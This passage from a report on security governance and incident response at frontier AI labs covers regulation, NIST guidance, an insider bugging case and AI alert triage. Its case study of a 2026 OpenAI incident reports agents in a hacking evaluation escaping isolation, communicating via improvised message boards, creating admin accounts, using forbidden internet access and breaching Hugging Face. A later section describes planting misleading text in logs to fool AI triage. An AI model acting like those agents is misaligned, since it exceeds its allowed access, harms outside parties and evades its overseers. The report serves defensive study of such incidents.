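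The frameworks are weakest on authority. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The frameworks generally include security controls against theft, but most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

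These scores measure what companies had put in writing by 2025, so a firm with good practices but little documentation would score badly. They also involve subjective judgement. Still, companies could improve their governance by adopting commitments that others have already made. A company that combined the best governance commitments of all 12 would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

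The newest commitments are voluntary and come from the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards will largely determine whether the auditors examine protection against theft and spying or only how models behave.

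| Rule | Does it cover security? | Who has to be responsible? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, including insiders | A board committee or independent body, and a senior executive outside research and product development | The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it carries large fines |
| SB 53 | Yes, for unreleased weights | The company decides | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million |
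| Companies' own frameworks | Usually, as controls against theft | Rarely a named officer | Only through laws such as SB 53 |
| White House accord | Depends on the coming standards | An internal safety team, checked by an outside auditor | No, the commitments are voluntary |

Most of these legal requirements won't apply to a small research organisation, because SB 53's main duties cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the EU's security requirements cover only the most capable models. For an organisation like Apollo Research, the partners who share unreleased models with it probably have more influence over its security than any regulator, because they can stop sharing.

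### Four ways to govern security from outside

In RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They found that such a system needs a capable body to lead it, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for firms that do not comply. When one of these is weak, firms comply less. They also set out four possible ways to enforce security standards in AI.

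| Model | Who takes part | Who checks | Strongest sanction | RAND's rating for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Government inspectors and testers | Suspension of operations | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want government business | An outside assessor | Loss of approval | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | An outside auditor and an industry committee | Loss of certification | Medium-low |
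| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that volunteer | Nobody, as a rule | None | Low |

The ratings are RAND's judgement, since nobody has tried these systems on AI labs. They depend mostly on who can refuse to take part. A voluntary scheme that demands too much will lose its members, so such schemes tend to demand less. The drawback of government standards is their cost, which Mitch and colleagues expect to be higher than for the other systems. They conclude that the choice of system depends on how dangerous frontier AI is likely to become. If it could cause a catastrophe, strict government standards may be justified, while a lower estimate of the risk favours certification or voluntary cooperation.

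The White House accord falls between the bottom two rows of the table because companies joined voluntarily, as in self-regulation, but accepted outside auditors, as in certification. SB 53 has legal force but lets each company write most of its own requirements, so it lacks the common standard that would make RAND's first model strong.

Even government inspectors could fail to notice that a security lead with an impressive title has no power. The history of the nuclear weapons laboratories suggests that officials easily end up checking paperwork rather than actual authority. An auditor who wants to know whether a lab's security staff can really block work should ask for the launches and access requests they refused in the past year, the names of the people who overruled them, and the risk acceptances those people signed. If the lab has no such records, or if security staff refused nothing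 all year, the auditor should ask the engineers why.

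## Who does what in an incident

The power to stop work matters most during an incident, when a lab may have only minutes to decide and does not yet know what is happening. Much of the standard advice on these decisions comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced NIST's guidance from 2012. According to the new guidance, incidents were relatively rare back then, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves managers, lawyers, human resources staff and the owners of the affected systems.

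Nelson and colleagues wrote for all kinds of organisations, so a lab has to decide what its own researchers should do. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitoring tool reports that the account used for a three-week training run has started copying checkpoints to an unfamiliar storage address.

### From alert to incident

The security engineer on duty can see that the account used a valid credential, how fast the data is leaving and whether the address appears elsewhere in the logs, but not whether someone intended the transfer. A researcher may have changed the backup location on Friday afternoon, but only people on the project would know, and an engineer without their phone numbers may have to wait until Monday to ask. At 50 gigabytes an hour, 2.75 terabytes would be gone by 9 a.m. on Monday, more than enough for a complete copy of a 2-terabyte model.

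Someone also has to declare an incident, which starts the response plan. Nelson and colleagues recommend making this decision by comparing the known facts with criteria written in advance. A lab might decide, for example, that any unexplained movement of weights counts as an incident. Without such a rule and a named person to apply it, everyone who sees an alert may assume that someone else is handling it.

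The same person has to decide which incidents can wait. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, and suggest weighing factors such as how critical the asset is and how far the attacker has got. For example, an encrypted laptop left on a train can wait until the engineer has dealt with the checkpoints.

### The incident commander

Many organisations call the person who runs a response the incident commander. Nelson and colleagues use the term "incident lead" and suggest that organisations consider appointing one for each incident. The commander keeps track of what the team knows, gives each task to one person and sets the time of the next update. The commander doesn't have to be the best engineer on the team. In a larger incident, the commander should probably leave the technical work to others, because someone who spends an hour reading logs will lose track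 of what everyone else is doing.

Without a commander, responders can get in each other's way. One might disable the suspicious account while another is using it to trace where the data goes. Each might assume the other has phoned the cloud provider. In an incident that lasts for weeks, the commander has to leave written notes for their replacement, or the next shift will repeat work and miss unfinished tasks.

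The commander needs to know in advance what they are allowed to stop, because few people would weigh the costs calmly at 2 a.m. According to Nelson and colleagues, an incident policy should state who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and senior managers may keep the most disruptive decisions for themselves. A lab could let the commander pause any experiment for up to a day and require the chief executive's approval for a longer pause. If an hour's pause costs $20,000 in idle chips and a theft of the weights would cost $50 million, the pause is worthwhile if it has even a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing the theft.

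### Containment and evidence

The security engineer can revoke the credential, block the address or disconnect the whole cluster. Researchers know what each of these actions would break. For example, if the training run last saved its state two hours ago, stopping it loses only two hours of work. An engineer who doesn't know this might hesitate for fear of destroying three weeks of training.

The responders could also watch the intruder for a while to learn more. Nelson and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between understanding an attack and returning quickly to normal. Watching makes little sense while the intruder is transferring weights out of the lab, but may be worthwhile once the lab has blocked the transfer and wants to know how the intruder got the credential.

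Before anyone repairs the affected machine, a specialist should copy its disk and memory and record who made the copy and when. A hash of the copy can later show that nobody has altered it. A researcher who sees that the job has failed and restarts the machine can unintentionally destroy the evidence in its memory. Nelson and colleagues point out that not every incident needs the formal record of custody that a court might expect, since most malware infections never lead to a prosecution. But a lab rarely knows at the start whether an incident will need one. The lab should also restrict access to the incident records, which may describe unrepaired weaknesses or name a suspect who still works there.

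Next, the responders must find out how far the intruder got, which Nelson and colleagues consider one of the hardest parts of responding. If they examine only the machine that triggered the alarm, the intruder may carry on elsewhere. The security engineer can search other systems for the same address, while the researchers can list where else copies of the model exist, including any that were never inventoried.

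### Recovery and review

A security engineer can confirm that the intruder's accounts are gone, but researchers have to check whether they can still trust their work, because an intruder who could copy checkpoints might also have changed the training data. Someone responsible for both security and research should then approve the restart. If nobody has this job, the team will probably restart as soon as the code runs.

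Meanwhile, lawyers and managers decide whom to tell, such as partners, customers and regulators. They depend on the technical staff for the facts, and the commander has to keep guesses from the first hour out of public statements.

The 2012 guidance placed the review at the end. Nelson and colleagues now advise sharing lessons as soon as they emerge, because recovery can take months and other teams may have the same weakness. A review should give each repair an owner and a deadline, because a recommendation such as "Improve monitoring of checkpoints" is easy to agree with but leaves nobody responsible for the work.

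### On-call cover and rehearsals

The Saturday alert shows that a lab also needs a researcher on call for each large run, although labs tend to think of on-call duty as a job for security or infrastructure staff. If each person misses one call in ten, adding a backup cuts the chance that nobody answers from 10% to 1%. This assumes that they miss calls independently, which isn't true if, for example, both are asleep on the same flight to a conference.

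If an outside firm monitors systems at night, Nelson and colleagues say the contract should state what the firm may do on the client's behalf, such as immediately switching off a service. If the firm can only email an office that opens on Monday, it can do little about a weekend theft except record it.

In the simplest kind of rehearsal, often called a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imaginary incident. In more realistic drills, they revoke a credential or stop a test job. A rehearsal may reveal that the contact list is stored on the system that is assumed to have failed, or that nobody has run the shutdown program since the lab rebuilt its cluster. Researchers should take part so that they know before a real incident that the commander has the authority to stop their experiments.

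### Early warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already had monitoring tools, on-call staff and a response team, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail what they did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity. Responders trace it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
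| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline and preserve its storage. |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified attacker. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data. |
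| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI reports unusual account activity. Nothing yet suggests a link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to its own models and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

The first alert in this table came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The tool worked, and the responders traced the activity to the right evaluation. But the evaluation was a hacking test, which gave them an innocent explanation for what they saw. The researchers who designed the test were best placed to say that the agents should not have been probing the surrounding network. It is unclear whether anyone asked them that night.

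Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Responders came across a message board again on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board in early July and did not see the significance of the agents' communication. One commander with a single record of the earlier signs might have connected them, though this is easier to say with hindsight. Executives had also already received the employees' warnings about monitoring.

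The two companies found the link on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI's responders had preserved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and that it had found the same outside account in its investigation. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the files to clean up, the companies might have taken longer to find the link.

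In its public disclosure, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the intrusion on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had begun to reconstruct events with its own open-source models before the two teams made contact. OpenAI's responders contained the source of the breach.

Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report incidents, such as an attack on them from a system inside the organisation. This matters more for a lab that tests hacking agents than for most companies. Many AI companies ignored Wiz when it told them about leaked secrets. A lab that ignores such warnings could be the last to learn what its own agents are doing.

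### The whole-company response

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running and initially cut off outgoing network access for everything in the affected environment. It also started rebuilding the compromised cluster.

Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the model family most involved had shut down. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. Responders can only shut down the copies they know about, and a research team is more likely than a security team to remember an obscure checkpoint. This is another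 reason to keep the inventory up to date, since compiling one during an emergency is much harder.

Teams across the company reported regularly to executives, and OpenAI briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee. Outside organisations did work that OpenAI's staff could not do, or could not do credibly. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main technical findings. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined why the models had behaved as they did. JFrog, whose software had the flaws the agents used, reproduced those flaws and tested the repairs.

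These outsiders were not equally independent. OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist the company's outside lawyers. This arrangement is normal, but it gives the client much control over what becomes public. METR and Redwood Research planned to publish their own findings and the terms on which they had worked. A lab that wants outsiders to believe its account should agree to such terms before it knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

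OpenAI was also more cautious about restarting work after 20 July. In early July, hacking evaluations had resumed two days after responders found agents in control of an internal service. This time, OpenAI considered each type of work separately and did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking evaluations.

### What centralising incident response changed

OpenAI concluded that such incidents don't fit neatly into either safety or security, and decided to centralise its incident response. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing response plan for AI safety, apparently instead of forming a single new team. The protocol is meant to define which behaviours staff must escalate, how, and which teams must take part. It should also settle who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

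The clearest change is that OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause work if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a good enough reason to stop it, but the new rule makes pausing the default when an alert is unresolved. Monitors that examine models' reasoning and actions now alert security and research staff, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

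The rule brings researchers into the decision from the start, but it gives everyone a reason to call alerts false. If 20 serious alerts a month each stopped an experiment for three hours, the lab would lose 60 hours of experiment time a month. Under that pressure, staff could soon start dismissing alerts that are probably false but haven't been conclusively shown to be. Someone outside the project should regularly recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

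OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, when it already knew what to look for. The estimate is also about detection, and a tool had already detected trouble on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. An earlier page helps only if the people who receive it make a better decision, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than the monitors.

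Much of this remains a plan. OpenAI had the alerts and paging in place when it wrote its technical report, but it described the new protocol largely in the future tense and said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response. OpenAI could test the protocol well by replaying the 27 June alert as a rehearsal, with staff who don't know the date, to see whether they stop the run.

### The recording device at OpenAI

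In an insider case, the lab has to investigate one of its own staff without warning them. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October.

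*Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and that his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. The actions described below are their allegations, which have not yet been tested at trial.

It is unclear why staff looked behind the television. They may have been doing a routine sweep, which RAND recommends from SL3 upward, or someone may have noticed the device by chance. The difference matters to other labs because a chance find would be weak evidence that OpenAI's physical security works.

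The room had no camera when the device was placed there, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then added a camera, which allegedly recorded him entering and checking behind the television. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) describes this camera as hidden. On the same day, he allegedly left a bag in another room, and security staff who opened it found his identification and a similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

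OpenAI's staff apparently chose to watch for a few days instead of questioning everyone who had been near the room. Going straight to a hidden recorder is much stronger evidence than having been near the room, which proves very little. The approach was also fairly safe, because staff who knew about the recorder could keep sensitive conversations out of the room. The lab still had to limit who knew about the investigation, since one careless message could have warned the person it was looking for.

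Computer monitoring added more circumstantial evidence. The complaint alleges that the engineer repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about building addresses and about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Most employees have innocent reasons to ask where a meeting is, so these searches alone would hardly have justified an investigation and became meaningful only after staff found the device. OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the recorder and identify who planted it, but it is hard to tell how much the models added to the camera footage.

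The FBI and prosecutors could arrest the suspect and ask a court to hold him, which OpenAI could not do. They also looked at his life outside the company. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), prosecutors say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him to an AI venture, and that he was days from leaving the country. His lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a family visit during his paternity leave, and planned to return to California.

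The people who used the room also had a role. A technician can estimate how long a device was recording, but only those at the meetings know what they discussed in that time. A lab needs their help to judge which plans or research ideas to treat as exposed. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but that statement doesn't cover what a microphone might have picked up.

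The case also shows why labs should handle evidence carefully from the first day. Constantin reports that at a hearing in November, the judge worried that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should. A lab that uses AI to identify a suspect should keep the original footage and logs, along with its prompts and the model's outputs. The defendant's lawyers will want to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and the lab should check this itself before it dismisses anyone.

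### Whether response teams and rehearsals reduce losses

Security vendors often publish surveys in which companies with response teams and rehearsed plans report much cheaper breaches than companies without them. But the surveys' sponsors often sell response services, and companies usually estimate their own losses. Well-managed companies may also be more likely to rehearse, the same selection problem as with CISOs.

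Surveys of the average cost per breach can mislead even when every company answers honestly. Suppose two companies each suffer one breach that costs $5 million and nine that cost $100,000 each, so both lose $5.9 million. The company with a response team detects all ten and reports an average of $590,000. The other detects only the largest and reports an average of $5 million. Comparing these averages would suggest that the team had cut the cost of a breach by 88%, although it had saved nothing.

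In NIST's guidance, Nelson and colleagues suggest exercises to check procedures and train new staff, but don't estimate how much money the exercises save. A fairer test would randomly assign rehearsals among the divisions of a large company, then compare how quickly each division contained a surprise mock attack. This would measure speed rather than losses, but would avoid most of the problems above.

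At OpenAI, 23 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the discovery of the link to Hugging Face, which shows that having a response team is not enough. The response on 5 July did end the agents' control of one service, and nobody knows what would have happened without that response.

Incident rehearsals are cheap, so a lab can reasonably decide whether to run them even when the evidence is weak. If 12 people spend two hours on a rehearsal every quarter, at $200 per person per hour, the lab spends $19,200 a year. With a 20% yearly chance of a serious incident, the rehearsals pay for themselves if they save an average of $96,000 per incident. A large lab could lose that much in a few hours of idle computing. A permanent response team is harder to justify this way because it costs far more.

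### When AI sorts the alerts first

Nelson and colleagues say that organisations need software to reduce alerts to a number people can read. Traditional software does this with fixed rules and statistics. An AI model can also read the surrounding logs, look up the owner of the account involved and write a short explanation of what may have happened.

Suppose a lab gets 10,000 alerts a day, ten of which deserve investigation, and an AI system forwards 90% of those ten and 1% of the rest to staff. The staff then receive about 109 alerts a day, nine of which deserve investigation. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 18 hours, which three people could manage. Reading all 10,000 would take more than 200 people. Without the AI, three people reading 109 alerts a day at random would find one that deserves investigation about every nine days.

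The AI still dismisses one important alert a day, and the lab will have trouble noticing. If staff recheck 100 of the dismissed alerts every day, they have only about a 1% chance of finding that day's mistake. They will learn more by planting alerts from realistic mock attacks. If they plant 50, the AI in the example should dismiss about five, and a sudden rise to 15 would show that something had gone wrong. Planted alerts can only test for the kinds of attack staff have thought of, so some random checks are still worthwhile.

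Attackers can also plant misleading text in the logs that an AI system reads. An intruder might name a file so that it appears to come from an authorised security test. People fall for such tricks too, but an AI system that is fooled once may be fooled the same way hundreds of times in a night. The system should therefore dismiss an alert only on the basis of records that the intruder could not have changed, such as the lab's list of approved tests.

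Even a genuine record can be misleading. The activity on 27 June did come from an approved hacking evaluation, and an AI system with only this information might also have dismissed the alert. Before each experiment, researchers should write down which systems it may touch, which addresses it may contact and how long it should run. The AI or an engineer can then compare the alert with the plan and see whether the test has exceeded its limits. Security staff can't write these plans alone because they don't know enough about the experiment.

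AI triage also leaves the people on call with fewer alerts, most of them difficult. New staff no longer learn the work by dealing with easy ones, so rehearsals become more important. A lab can let the AI take steps that are easy to undo, such as pausing a job or suspending a credential for an hour, and leave people to decide whether to delete data, contact another company or accuse a colleague. A named person should also approve the types of alert that the AI can close on its own, and review that list whenever a closed alert turns out to have been real.
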